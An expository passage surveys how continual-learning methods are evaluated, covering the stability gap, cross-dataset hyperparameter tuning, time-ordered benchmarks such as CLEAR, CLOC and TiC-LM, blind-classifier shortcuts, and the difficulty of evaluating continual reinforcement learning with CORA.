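Most evaluators test a network only when it has finished a task. Matthias De Lange, Gido van de Ven and Tinne Tuytelaars tested after every training step instead. They found that accuracy on old tasks often drops sharply just after a new task begins and then recovers. They named this drop the stability gap, and it occurs even with methods that replay old examples.

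Replay can't prevent the drop entirely because the stored examples have little effect until the network's error on them rises. At the moment of the switch, that error is low, so almost all of the first corrections come from the new data.

The two-weight model from the mathematics of task order shows this numerically. Suppose the model has already learned task B, so its weights are (0.5, 0.5), which sum to 1 as B requires. It then learns task A, which needs a first weight of 1, while replaying B perfectly. Training takes tiny steps that reduce the sum of the squared errors on the two tasks. The weights end at (1, 0), which satisfies both tasks, so a test at the end would detect no forgetting. But on the way there, the sum of the weights rises to 1.14 before returning to 1.

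De Lange and colleagues therefore proposed recording the network's lowest accuracy on each old task after learning it, as well as its final accuracy. This can take a lot of computation. In Hsu and colleagues' version of split MNIST, each task takes about 375 training steps. Testing on all 10,000 test images after every step would require nearly 19 million classifications over the five tasks, compared with 50,000 for testing only at the end of each task. Using a smaller test set or testing less often reduces the computation, but less frequent testing may miss a short drop in accuracy.

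The stability gap matters when a system is used while it is still training. If a company retrains a model overnight and replaces the old version in the morning, nobody uses the weights from the middle of training, but a robot that learns while it works has to act with them. GDumb has no stability gap because it trains from scratch each time, but scoring it after every step of split MNIST would require training almost 1,900 networks.

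### Tuning on one scenario and scoring on another

Designers usually tune a method by running it through the whole sequence of tasks with many settings, then report the result of the best settings on that same sequence. A system in use cannot do this, because its later tasks have not happened yet. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, add that many researchers choose the settings by accuracy on the test images themselves.

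Cha and Cho's protocol uses two datasets, split into the same number of tasks with the same number of classes. On the tuning dataset, the evaluator tries 30 random combinations of settings, each with five class orders, for 150 runs per method. The evaluator then applies the best combination, unchanged, to five class orders of the other dataset, and only these five runs count towards the score. They carried out about 8,000 runs this way, all class-incremental.

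The table shows their results for two sets of 100 ImageNet classes with no class in common, each split into ten tasks. The methods did not use pretraining. "Average" is the mean of the accuracies after each task, and "final" is the accuracy after the last one, both in percent.

| Method | Tuning classes, average | New classes, average | New classes, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 72.9 | 77.1 | 70.2 |
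| FOSTER | 72.0 | 68.4 | 61.5 |
| MEMO | 71.3 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| WA | 69.5 | 72.9 | 59.9 |
| PODNet | 68.7 | 71.8 | 57.5 |
| BiC | 67.3 | 71.8 | 58.8 |
| iCaRL | 61.3 | 63.4 | 42.4 |
| Plain replay | 59.9 | 61.5 | 44.3 |

The new classes seem to be easier, since most averages went up, so the methods' ranks are more informative than their scores. FOSTER fell from second place to sixth and MEMO from third to fifth. A ninth method, BEEF, has no score because its training failed numerically with some class orders. FOSTER, MEMO and BEEF are the newest of the nine, and their designers had reported slightly better results than DER's. Cha and Cho conclude that the usual way of tuning had made these newer methods look better than they are.

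The results were milder when measured by final accuracy, with MEMO and FOSTER still second and third on the new classes, ahead of all the older methods except DER. BEEF also trained without trouble in another version of the test, which began with 50 classes and then added five tasks of ten classes each. It matched DER there, averaging 81.3 percent to DER's 81.2.

Cha and Cho's results also allow a cleaner comparison, in which only the source of the settings changes. The test used half of the CIFAR-100 classes in six tasks, and the settings came from either the other half of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet photographs.

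| Method | Final accuracy, settings from CIFAR-100 | Final accuracy, settings from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| DER | 68.0 | 64.8 |
| FOSTER | 66.5 | 65.3 |
| MEMO | 64.6 | 50.6 |
| PODNet | 62.6 | 61.3 |
| WA | 61.4 | 56.1 |
| BiC | 58.2 | 39.7 |

MEMO lost 14 points and BiC more than 18, while FOSTER and PODNet hardly changed. BiC dates from 2019, so the newest methods aren't the only ones sensitive to settings. In the opposite direction, when the test used ImageNet classes, all eight methods with scores did slightly better with settings from CIFAR-100 than with settings from other ImageNet classes.

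That odd result suggests that luck in the search matters a lot. By my count, the options Cha and Cho list allow 5,000 combinations of settings for plain replay and 50 million for FOSTER, yet the search draws only 30 at random for each.

 

The search also found no settings better than the published ones for FOSTER and MEMO. Cha and Cho ranked combinations of settings by the harmonic mean of final and average accuracy. On the tuning classes, FOSTER's published settings scored 65.0 on this measure, and the best of the 30 random combinations scored 64.5. For MEMO, the scores were 64.4 and 63.9. A low score on the new classes may therefore mean that the method is weak or that 30 combinations were too few to find good settings, though a user who can't run a longer search would get the same result either way.

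Pretrained methods showed the same sensitivity. With settings chosen using bird photographs, EASE finished a ten-task sequence of ImageNet-R classes with 63.4 percent accuracy, the lowest of six methods. With settings chosen using other ImageNet-R classes, it reached 78.3 percent and came second. RanPAC came first both times, at 80.4 and 80.7 percent.

RanPAC, which barely varied across Lai and colleagues' 90 sequences, was sensitive to which dataset its settings came from. Cha and Cho ran it on 20 tasks from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image networks often get wrong. With settings from ImageNet-R, its final accuracy over five class orders averaged 38.5 percent with a standard deviation of 31.1 points, so it must have collapsed on some of them. With settings from the bird photographs, the average was 63.0 percent and the standard deviation only 1.4 points.

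Cha and Cho acknowledge that their protocol takes many runs and assumes that the designer knows in advance how many tasks will come and how many classes each will have. They consider a test with a completely unpredictable future too harsh. They also expect similar problems in other areas, including reinforcement learning.

Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) adapt the idea in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*. They choose their settings on held-out images from the first task and keep them fixed for the rest of the sequence. This takes less computation and is realistic, since a system in use has data from its first task. But a network on its first task has no earlier tasks to forget, so this search can't identify which settings best prevent forgetting.

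### One pass, a fixed memory and mixed tasks

Li, Liu and colleagues rebuilt 19 methods in one software library and reproduced most of the published accuracies to within about two points. They then removed three conveniences of the usual tests.

The usual tests let a method go over each task's images many times. In a stricter version, each image arrives only once, as in the streaming experiments with video, and the images come in batches of ten. With this change, the average accuracy of LwF, which starts from random weights, fell from 44.9 to 13.5 percent over ten tasks of CIFAR-100. The final accuracy of two pretrained methods fell less, from 82.9 to 79.1 percent for L2P and from 91.8 to 88.1 percent for RanPAC. On CIFAR-10, EWC scored exactly 10 percent in every run, which is what a network gets by giving the same answer to every image.

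These drops combine any extra forgetting with weaker initial learning, because a network that starts from random weights learns less when it sees each image only once. An offline baseline trained with the same single pass over shuffled images would help separate the two. The single-pass rule also does not remove the advantage of pretraining.

Memory use is also hard to compare, because some methods store images and others store features, old copies of the network or extra weights. *LibContinual* converts all of these into megabytes. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's final accuracy rose from about 35 percent with 4 MB to 91.4 percent with 100 MB, while WA reached 82.3 percent with nearly the same amount. More memory helped some pretrained methods very little. On Tiny ImageNet, for example, RanPAC improved from 88.3 to 89.6 percent when its memory grew from 16 to 439 MB.

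The upper end of this scale is generous, since 100 MB would hold about 32,500 CIFAR-10 images at one byte per colour value, almost two thirds of the training set. The budget also excludes the main network. The pretrained network that RanPAC uses has about 86 million weights, which take up some 340 MB at four bytes each, so the "16 MB" figure covers only the memory used for continual learning, not the whole system. For this reason, Li, Liu and colleagues plot pretrained methods separately from those that start from random weights.

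Their third change was to mix classes from different datasets within a task. They used five datasets: CIFAR-10, clothing, printed letters, handwritten digits and house numbers. In the ordinary version, each dataset was one task. For the mixed version, they pooled all the classes and assigned them to tasks at random, so a task might contain a handwritten 7, a dog and an aeroplane. A home robot might similarly encounter a new plant and new shoes on the same day.

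| Method | One dataset per task | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 87.1 | 58.0 |
| InfLoRA | 83.7 | 57.1 |
| DualPrompt | 73.5 | 52.8 |
| WA | 83.6 | 71.5 |
| iCaRL | 81.2 | 81.8 |
| LwF | 39.8 | 54.9 |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | 52.9 | 76.8 |

The table gives final accuracy in percent. RanPAC lost 29 points, and MoE-Adapter4CL, which sends different inputs to different small sub-networks, gained 24. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that methods such as RanPAC and DualPrompt rely on shared features among the classes in a task, which unrelated classes lack.

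Another possible explanation is that mixing separates similar classes. When all the handwritten digits are in one task, the network learns to tell a 3 from an 8 by training on both together. Mixing often puts them in different tasks, and then a method that stores no images never trains on both together. This could explain why iCaRL, which replays images, was unaffected. But Lai and colleagues found the reverse for L2P, which did best when similar classes were spread over different tasks, whereas in the five-dataset test it lost 17 points from mixing. The classes in that test differ far more than those within CIFAR-100, so the two results may not conflict, but they don't show that mixed tasks are always harder.

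### Which layers may change

*Same Methods, Different Rankings* treats the choice of trainable layers as a rule of the test, though researchers often consider it a technical detail. The study ran five methods, including EWC, LwF and GEM (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato), on a network of eight blocks of layers. Training updated only the last one, two, three or six blocks, or all eight. The study tested each combination of method and trainable blocks on five datasets, with 11 task orders for each dataset.

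For each order, the researchers ranked the five methods at every depth and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of methods in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The average tau between depths ranged from 0.49 on pictures of clothing to 0.79 on handwritten Japanese characters. Five methods form ten pairs, so changing the depth reversed the order of about two and a half pairs on average for the clothing and about one for the characters. The rankings differed most between training very few blocks and training all of them.

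For LwF on the clothing pictures, training more blocks led to larger updates and more forgetting. This agrees with Hayes and Kanan's result on time-ordered video.

Several features of the experiment limit how far its result generalizes. The network started from random weights, so the frozen blocks contained random features, whereas designers normally freeze layers that have already learned something useful. All depths also shared the same learning rate and method settings. A penalty that suits one trainable block may be far too strong or too weak for eight, so part of the reordering may be an effect of tuning, as the study acknowledges. Some of it may also be due to chance. Repeating each run at the same depth with new random weights would show how much the rankings change when depth does not. The study covers only the task-incremental scenario, where scores are high and small differences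 can swap the ranks of two methods.

### The case for simple rules

Realistic rules also make it harder to find out why a method fails. The trainable-depth study uses a standard network and names the task at test time to control for everything but depth. Farquhar and Gal recommend a simple test, class-incremental split MNIST, as a first check. They also allow a designer to drop any of their five requirements if the application justifies it and the paper mentions it prominently. For example, unrestricted retraining on old tasks is reasonable for a system that learns in a simulator.

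This defence works for experiments that compare two conditions. Farquhar and Gal's blocked answers isolate the effect of knowing the task because nothing else changes, and small digits work as well for that as photographs would. The defence doesn't work when a researcher offers a single score obtained under easy rules as evidence of a general ability. EWC's 97.7 percent is accurate for tests that name the task, but it is a very poor predictor of how EWC performs without that information.

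Changing one rule at a time can still miss failures that appear only when rules are combined. For example, a method may cope with a single pass or with unfamiliar settings but not with both. Five rules with two options each give 32 different tests. At Cha and Cho's 155 runs per test, each method would need 4,960 runs. An evaluator with a particular use in mind needs far fewer. For a household robot that sees everything once, has a fixed memory and is never told which task it is facing, only the tuning data and the trainable layers are left to vary, which makes four tests.

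## Data kept in its natural time order, and reviews of existing benchmarks

Researchers who build a benchmark usually fix the rules of the test but describe the stream itself only loosely. Korte and colleagues checked 14 widely used benchmarks for five properties:

| Property | Meaning | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How varied the data in a task are | Usually only a number of classes or the name of a dataset |
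| Order | What comes before what, in blocks or mixed | The general pattern, but often not the actual sequence |
| Similarity | How alike the tasks are | Often how the designers built the tasks, rarely how alike they are |
| Change | Whether the data shift suddenly or gradually | Stated for most benchmarks |
| Access | What the learner knows about tasks and their boundaries | Fixed for all 14, though not always stated |

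Two papers can both report results on Split CIFAR-100 even though their models were trained on different sequences. Researchers have used anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per task, and they commonly draw a new grouping and order of the classes for each run. Readers can't tell from the name whether the classes within a task resembled each other. The word "task" is equally imprecise, since researchers use it both for telling apart two handwritten digits and for a whole dataset of instructions for a language model.

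Only one of the 14 benchmarks, a series of robot manipulation tasks called Continual World, comes with a numerical measure of similarity. The measure is how much learning each task helped with each of the others. These numbers come from one agent, and another might give different ones.

None of the benchmarks lets an evaluator vary how suddenly the data shift and how they are presented separately. Most of those with sudden shifts deliver the data in blocks that the learner can go over repeatedly. If a method does worse on them than on a gradual, single-pass stream, either the suddenness or the presentation could be the reason. Korte and colleagues chose the benchmarks as illustrations, so their findings don't measure how common each omission is in the field.

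In *CLAD*, Verwimp, Yang and colleagues (2022) searched the 2021 papers of three leading conferences for titles with words such as "continual" or "forget" and kept the 60 relevant ones. In 90 percent of the 188 main experiments in the classification papers, each class belonged to a single task and the switch between tasks was sudden. Another 8.5 percent changed the appearance of the images but not the mix of classes. Only 1.5 percent, about three experiments, included more gradual change. Verwimp and colleagues concluded that most benchmarks are extreme cases of continual learning. They were introducing a more gradual benchmark of their own, and the survey covers one year of mostly computer vision, but the gap between 90 and 1.5 percent is too large to depend much on how they interpreted the experiments.

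Farquhar and Gal responded to weak tests with a list of requirements. In *CLEVA-Compass*, Mundt, Lang and colleagues (2022) argue that no single list can be right, because different applications call for different scenarios. They attribute the variety of tests to the influence of neighbouring fields. A researcher influenced by online learning shows the learner each example once, while one influenced by open-world learning includes inputs of unknown kinds.

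They offer a chart instead of a list. Researchers fill it in for each method to show what the method prioritizes and which measurements its designers reported, so a reader can see what is missing for a fair comparison. The chart can show that two scores aren't comparable, but someone still has to rerun the methods under the same conditions to compare them.

### Testing each item before training on it

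An evaluator can keep data in the order in which it arose instead of inventing an order. Photographs, for example, have upload dates, and collections of web pages have crawl dates. The learner predicts each new item's label, and the evaluator scores the prediction before the learner trains on the item. This is called prequential evaluation, and the score is often called online accuracy.

Suppose a program has to name the city in five holiday photographs, in the order in which people uploaded them:

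| Photograph | Prediction | Correct label, then used for training | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rome | Paris | 0% |
| 2 | Paris | Paris | 50% |
| 3 | Paris | Paris | 67% |
| 4 | Paris | Rome | 50% |
| 5 | Rome | Rome | 60% |

The program is tested on each photograph before it trains on it, so the evaluator doesn't have to set any aside for testing. The score also measures how well the program did while it was in use. But it doesn't measure whether the program could still recognize the first photograph at the end, which requires a separate test on earlier photographs.

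A variant takes the program's confidence into account. *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) describes a measure called online codelength:

codelength = log₂(number of classes) − [log₂ p(2) + log₂ p(3) + … + log₂ p(N)]

Here p(i) is the probability the program gave to the correct label of item i before training on it, and a lower total is better. If the program above gave the correct city probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.7 for photographs 2 to 5, its codelength would be 6.3 bits. A program that always gave each of the two cities a probability of one half would have a codelength of 5 bits. The first program is right three times out of five, but its confident mistake on photograph 4 adds more bits than it saves on the others.

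With both measures, the stream pauses while the learner trains. *Real Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) removes that pause. The evaluator tests every method on every incoming item, but a method that takes twice as long to train can train on only half the stream.

### CLEAR: training on one period and testing on the next

*The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022) covers a longer period. It uses 7.8 million images uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr between 2004 and 2014, sorted by date into 11 equal groups of about 700,000. Each group except the first has 3,300 labelled images, 300 for each of 11 classes. Ten of the classes are things whose appearance changes over the years, such as computers, cameras and dresses, and the last is a background class.

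They compared two protocols. In the ordinary one, the learner trains on 70 percent of a period's labelled images and is tested on the other 30 percent. In the streaming protocol, the learner trains on all of a period's labelled images and is tested on the next period's, which then become training data. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Ordinary, same period | Ordinary, next period | Streaming, next period |
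|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | 77.8 | 75.7 | 78.8 |
| Replay | 77.3 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| EWC | 76.6 | 74.3 | 77.1 |
| GDumb | 66.0 | 64.3 | 67.4 |
| LwF on pretrained features | 91.6 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

Lin, Shi and colleagues conclude that testing on the same period a model was trained on inflates scores. The effect is consistent but small over one period, at 1.7 to 2.8 points for networks trained from scratch and about one point or less with pretrained features. It grows with time, and in one run with pretrained features, the model trained on the first labelled period scored 90 percent on that period and 82 percent on the tenth.

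The streaming scores are higher than the ordinary next-period ones because the learner has 43 percent more training images. For the networks trained from scratch, the gain from the extra images is larger than the loss from testing on later ones. Comparing only the 77.8 and 78.8 for LwF might lead a reader to conclude that future images are easier to classify than current ones.

GDumb's last place is more informative because it had done well on artificially divided datasets. Lin, Shi and colleagues attribute its poor result to the images changing smoothly, so that a learner does better by building on its earlier training than by starting from scratch each time. Favouring recent images in the buffer also raised the streaming accuracy of a plain network trained only on that buffer, from 71.6 to 77.2 percent.

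The labelled images may be easier to classify than most images. CLIP ranked the images in each period by how well they matched a description of each class, and only the top 0.1 percent went to human checkers. That probably favours clear, typical pictures of each class.

The benchmark also uses some familiar names for different measures. Its "backward transfer" is the average accuracy on earlier periods, not a change in accuracy, so LwF's score of 79.6 percent doesn't mean it improved by 79.6 points.

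### CLOC and the value of the last label

In 2021, Zhipeng Cai, Ozan Sener and Vladlen Koltun built CLOC, a much larger stream, from the same Flickr collection. It contains about 39 million photographs, which *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) dates to between 2007 and 2014. The learner has to predict which of 712 regions of the world each photograph comes from. The photographs already carried location data, so they didn't need labelling by hand. Cai and colleagues showed that the data change strongly over time, and that ordinary training on shuffled images gives only 10 to 20 percent accuracy on held-out photographs.

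They used a restricted form of prequential testing. According to *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023), images arrived in batches of 256, and the model was tested only on images in the next batch that a different user had uploaded. That paper tests on the next image, whoever uploaded it. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) notes that recent work has mostly adopted this unfiltered version. Its method almost doubled the best previous accuracy on that version. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

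The filter matters because people upload photographs in albums, so neighbouring ones often come from the same place. In the five-photograph example, a program that ignored the photographs and repeated the last label would have made the same predictions from photograph 2 onwards.

Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, tested such a program, which they call a blind classifier. It predicts the most common label among the last few items. On CLOC it scored 17 percent using the last ten labels, compared with a random baseline of 2 percent. On CGLM, a time-ordered stream of more than 400,000 photographs of landmarks in 10,788 classes, it scored 50 percent by repeating the last label, compared with a random baseline of 0.01 percent.

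They then built OverAdapt, a neural network that exploits the same shortcut. It trains only its output layer, and only on the newest images. The table compares it with networks whose layers were all trainable. "Old images" is accuracy at the end of training on test images from the whole stream. All figures are percentages.

| Training | CGLM, next images | CGLM, old images | CLOC, next images | CLOC, old images |
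|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverAdapt | 82 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Whole network, newest images | 78 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Whole network, random past images | 34 | 42 | 14 | 18 |

On CGLM, OverAdapt beat the best existing method by more than 30 points while retaining almost nothing. The choice of training images made far more difference than the choice of trainable layers. Several earlier methods also trained on the newest images, so part of their apparent progress may have come from the same shortcut.

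### Testing slightly further ahead

Hammoud and colleagues propose near-future accuracy, which skips S items before each test. After training on item t, the learner predicts the label of item t + 1 + S, and the evaluator averages the results as before. Setting S to zero gives ordinary online accuracy. With S = 2 in the five-photograph example, the program that repeats labels would wrongly predict Paris for photograph 4 after seeing photograph 1, and again for photograph 5 after seeing photograph 2.

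The evaluator sets the gap, S, to the smallest value at which the blind classifier does about as badly as random guessing, so that the data have little time to drift. This gave 256 images for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC. If CLOC's uploads were spread evenly over its years, 16,384 of them would cover a day or two.

With these gaps, OverAdapt's accuracy on CGLM fell by about 70 points, while networks that trained on random past images scored about the same as before and overtook it. In a further comparison, the best method was a replay method with a modified output layer, designed for ordinary continual learning rather than fast adaptation. Its near-future accuracy was 38 percent on CGLM and 16 percent on CLOC. It also retained old classes well, with 77 percent accuracy on CGLM. When each method could make only one training update per batch, a nearest-neighbour method using fixed features did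 best on CGLM, with 29 percent.

Hammoud and colleagues conclude that learners that adapt well also remember well. The measure may account for some of that agreement, because it doesn't count very fast adaptation. If photographs of a festival fill the next 10,000 places in the CLOC stream, the learner is tested on all of them before it trains on any. The measure can detect adaptation only to changes that last longer than the gap.

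Whether the shortcut is a fault also depends on the application. Software that sorts a user's photographs as they are uploaded should use the fact that the last one was from Paris. Even then, an evaluator should report the blind classifier's score beside the method's, because a network with 40 percent online accuracy on CGLM would do worse than a program that never uses the images. Cai and colleagues' filter is a more direct remedy when the evaluator knows what links neighbouring items. The gap doesn't require that knowledge, but the blind classifier detects only repeated labels, so other links between neighbours could remain.

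### Eleven years of web pages

Language models face the same problem when their training data age. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built a stream from 114 monthly releases, dated May 2013 to July 2024, of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The stream provides 2.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for training. The earlier time-ordered text benchmarks they list had 4 to 12 time steps, usually from a single kind of source such as Wikipedia or news.

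They first trained their models, most with 3 billion parameters, on 110 billion tokens from the first month. They then divided the rest of the training budget equally among the other 113 months, which came to about 2.9 billion tokens per month in the larger runs of 440 billion tokens. After each update, they tested the model on held-out pages from different months, measuring how much probability it gave to the actual text.

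To keep future information out of the stream, they removed duplicate pages only within each month. They also dropped a standard quality filter because it was trained on data from all the months. Following Cha and Cho, they chose hyperparameters using only the first ten steps.

The baseline was a series of seven models, each trained from scratch on all the data up to its cutoff date, with cutoffs about two years apart. A single model that kept learning nearly matched this series on general web pages with 2.6 times less computation, but it needed both replay and a learning rate that declined over the months. Since the baseline models could be almost two years out of date, the result doesn't show that continual training would match retraining from scratch every month.

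When replay gave every month seen so far an equal share of each update, new pages made up less than 1 percent of the update by the last month, and the models learned recent material poorly. Reserving half of each update for the current month worked better.

Remembering more sometimes hurt performance. Replay helped on questions about mathematics and on the documentation of NumPy, a stable programming library. It hurt on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, and on the documentation of PyTorch, a library that changes quickly. Old web pages about PyTorch may describe commands that no longer work. A high score on pages from 2015 can therefore mean that the model has kept outdated information its users would prefer it to forget.

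### Cutting a continuous stream into tasks

Even when data stays in its natural order, the evaluator must decide where one period ends and the next begins. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this choice on 40 weeks of traffic data from a Czech internet provider. They divided the same recording into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days (roughly 31, 9 or 6 tasks) and kept the model and training budget the same. Forecasting error, forgetting and backward transfer all changed substantially with task length across plain training, replay, EWC and LwF.

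Part of this follows from the definitions, since forgetting compares scores on tasks, and dividing the data differently produces different tasks. Korte and colleagues predict that if a learner ignores the task boundaries, moving them should change its measured forgetting but not its error on individual items. Many learners do use the boundaries. EWC, for instance, calculates at the end of each task which weights to protect. Filat and colleagues held out 10 percent of each task's data for testing, so in their experiment the division into tasks also determined the test data.

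They propose a check that an evaluator can run before training anything. It summarizes a set of tasks by two collections of distances: those between neighbouring tasks, and those between tasks further apart. The difference between two ways of cutting the stream is then

D = √(α × D(near)² + β × D(far)²)

where D(near) and D(far) compare the two collections and α and β are adjustable weights. The evaluator shifts the boundaries slightly, many times, and averages D between the original cut and the shifted ones. A high average means that the tasks depend heavily on exactly where the boundaries fall, as they would if a boundary lay next to a sudden change.

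The 9-day tasks were the most sensitive. Weekends may be one reason, since they make up between 22 and 44 percent of a 9-day period but only 27 to 32 percent of a 44-day one. Neighbouring short tasks can therefore differ even without a lasting change on the network.

### One recorded history

The main advantage of a recorded stream is that the pace and combination of its changes are real. Verwimp and colleagues' CLAD-C, for example, uses dashboard-camera images from three days and nights of driving in Chinese cities. Day turns to night gradually, a car can leave a highway for a city street within seconds, and most types of road user disappear for a while and then return. The learner must identify six types of road user. Tested at each switch between day and night, a network without protection against forgetting averaged 36.8 percent accuracy per class, and one with replay averaged 53.5 percent.

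Such combinations also make it hard to explain a drop in accuracy. Night images are darker and show fewer pedestrians, so if a network gets worse at recognizing pedestrians after dark, the cause may be the low light or the forgetting of a class it rarely sees. The recording contains no night with daytime crowds, which would help separate the two. *SHIFT*, a simulated driving dataset, includes graded changes in rain, fog, time of day and the number of pedestrians. This makes the factors easier to study separately, but the images are artificial. *ContinualDrive* (2026) is a benchmark for updating learned driving planners.

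An evaluator also can't use a recording to find out what would have happened in another order. Shuffling or reversing it produces an unrealistic history, in which the cameras of 2013 might come before those of 2005. Repeating the run doesn't solve this. Lin, Shi and colleagues ran each method on CLEAR five times, and the scores mostly varied by a few tenths of a point. That variation comes from random choices in training and in dividing the data, so we can learn little from it about how the methods would have done over a different decade.

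Pretraining can also undermine the time order. OverAdapt starts from a network pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures and described in 2018. The CLOC stream ends in 2014, so the pretraining data may already have included some of what the stream presents as new. Li, Armandpour and colleagues avoided this by training their language models from scratch, which few evaluators can afford. Most start from a released model, and Korte and colleagues point out that its training data are usually unpublished. Evaluators then cannot reliably check whether the later part of a stream is new to the model.

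## Why reinforcement learning is harder to evaluate than classification

A recorded stream is the same for every learner. For example, two image classifiers trained on the CLEAR benchmark receive the same photographs in the same order, regardless of how well either performs. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions partly determine what it observes next, so two agents in the same scenario receive different streams.

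Classification has other conveniences too. An evaluator can make tasks from a labelled dataset by dividing up its classes, and accuracy always lies between 0 and 1. In reinforcement learning, Baker and colleagues name three difficulties:

- Results can vary a lot within a training run, between runs, and between trials of a fixed policy.
- Rewards in different tasks may have different scales, or no upper limit.
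- It is hard to design tasks whose relations to one another are known.

### Agents that make their own data

An evaluator can give two reinforcement learning agents the same scenario and the same number of steps or attempts, but not the same data, because each agent's actions affect what it observes. In Cart-pole, a standard test, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Suppose two agents train for 10,000 steps each. One drops the pole every 20 steps, so it makes 500 attempts and mostly observes a falling pole. The other never drops it, so it makes one attempt and learns little about recovering from a steep tilt. If both agents got 500 attempts instead, the better one would get far more steps.

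Early differences can also persist. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* points out that poor exploration limits the evidence an agent has for adapting later. If a household robot never finds the kitchen during its first task, it may do badly on a later task in that room without having forgotten anything.

The same problem affects systems in commercial use. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes a system at the ride company Lyft that keeps learning which driver to send to which rider. Every match moves a driver, which changes the matches possible later. Lyft compared policies using switchback experiments, which alternate between policies over time. Even then, each policy starts with the drivers wherever the previous one left them.

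Cursor Tab, another commercial example, suggests code to programmers and retrains on their reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. It showed 21 percent fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 28 percent. If both are relative changes from the same starting point, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Showing fewer unwanted suggestions may well be an improvement, but the acceptance rate alone makes the change look much larger. A classifier must label every test image unless the tester allows it to abstain, so it cannot raise its accuracy by skipping some.

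### CORA: N tasks, M times

Powers, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *CORA*, propose a standard protocol in which an agent trains on N tasks in a fixed order and goes through the whole sequence M times. They provide four groups of tasks:

- Atari: six video games, with 50 million frames of training per visit and five cycles, or 1.5 billion frames in all.
- Procgen: six games whose levels a program generates, with 5 million frames per visit and five cycles. The agent trains on 200 levels of each game and is tested on the full range.
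- MiniHack: 15 navigation tasks, with easier versions for training and harder ones for testing.
- CHORES: four sequences of household tasks in simulated homes, where a picture shows the agent its goal.

At regular intervals, the evaluator pauses training and tests the agent on every task in the sequence. The results form a matrix like the accuracy matrix, but with many more rows, and each entry is a return (the total reward in an episode).

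CORA has two summary measures. For an old task i and a later task j,

forgetting = 10 × (best earlier return on i − return on i after training on j) / |highest return on i in the run|

Zero-shot transfer compares the agent with its own untrained network on a task i it has not yet trained on:

transfer = 10 × (return on i after training on j − return on i before any training) / |highest return on i in the run|

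For example, suppose an agent's highest return in one game is 800, and its return falls to 500 after it trains on the next game. Its forgetting is 10 × (800 − 500)/800 = 3.75. Suppose it then gets 140 in a third game before training on it, where an untrained agent gets 100. If the highest return in that game is later 400, transfer is 10 × (140 − 100)/400 = 1.

The table shows forgetting on the two groups of video games. IMPALA is an ordinary learning system with no protection against forgetting. CLEAR here is a replay method, unrelated to the photograph benchmark of the same name.

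| Method | Atari | Procgen |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| EWC | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Online EWC | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Progress & Compress | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| CLEAR | 1.1 | 0.7 |

EWC forgot the least on Atari and the most on Procgen. Its low forgetting on Atari could mean that it protected what it had learned or that it learned less, so Powers and colleagues also plot performance on every task throughout training. On Procgen, CLEAR had the lowest forgetting, but the plots show that it never learned one of the six games. It also did badly on unseen levels of two others, which a test on the 200 training levels would have missed.

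### How many episodes and how many runs

A trained classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same image, but a fixed policy may succeed in one episode and fail in the next because of a different starting position or random choices in its actions. CORA tests each task with ten episodes at each pause. If a policy succeeds in 70 percent of episodes, a ten-episode test has a standard error of 14.5 percentage points. A classifier that is right 90 percent of the time has a standard error of about 0.3 points on 10,000 test images. Matching that for the policy would take about 23,000 episodes.

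Powers and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging successive tests. On Procgen they average 20 tests spaced 250,000 steps apart, so each average covers 5 million steps, the length of the agent's whole visit to a game. This smooths the curves, but it would hide most of a short drop in performance such as the stability gap.

Noise can also look like forgetting. CORA's formula starts from the best of several earlier results, and the best of several noisy results is usually too high. Suppose an agent's true performance on the first game never changes, and each estimate has a standard error equal to 5 percent of its highest return. On average, the best of five estimates will be too high by about 5.8 percent of that return. This adds about 0.6 to the agent's forgetting score on CORA's scale, which is more than the difference between EWC and CLEAR on Atari.

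Training runs differ because the initial weights and the agent's exploration are random. In 2020, Stephanie Chan and colleagues proposed separate measures for variation within a run, between runs, and between trials of a fixed policy. For each kind of variation, they measured the usual spread and how bad the worst cases were.

Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 20 points. With five runs of each of two methods, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 12.6 points, so a true difference of 10 points would usually go undetected. Detecting it four times out of five, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, would take about 63 runs of each method. Powers and colleagues used five runs per experiment on the games and three on the household tasks. They report that a single Atari experiment takes weeks, so 63 runs would be impractical for most laboratories.

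In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues showed that some published comparisons on Atari games became much less certain once they accounted for the small number of runs. They recommended reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. If eight runs score 10, 12, 80, 82, 84, 86, 88 and 90, the ordinary mean is 66.5 and the interquartile mean is 83.

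The interquartile mean better describes a typical run, because a few outliers hardly affect it. But each run is a lifetime, and a quarter of the lifetimes in this example failed, so an evaluator should report the worst runs alongside the interquartile mean.

### Rewards without a common scale

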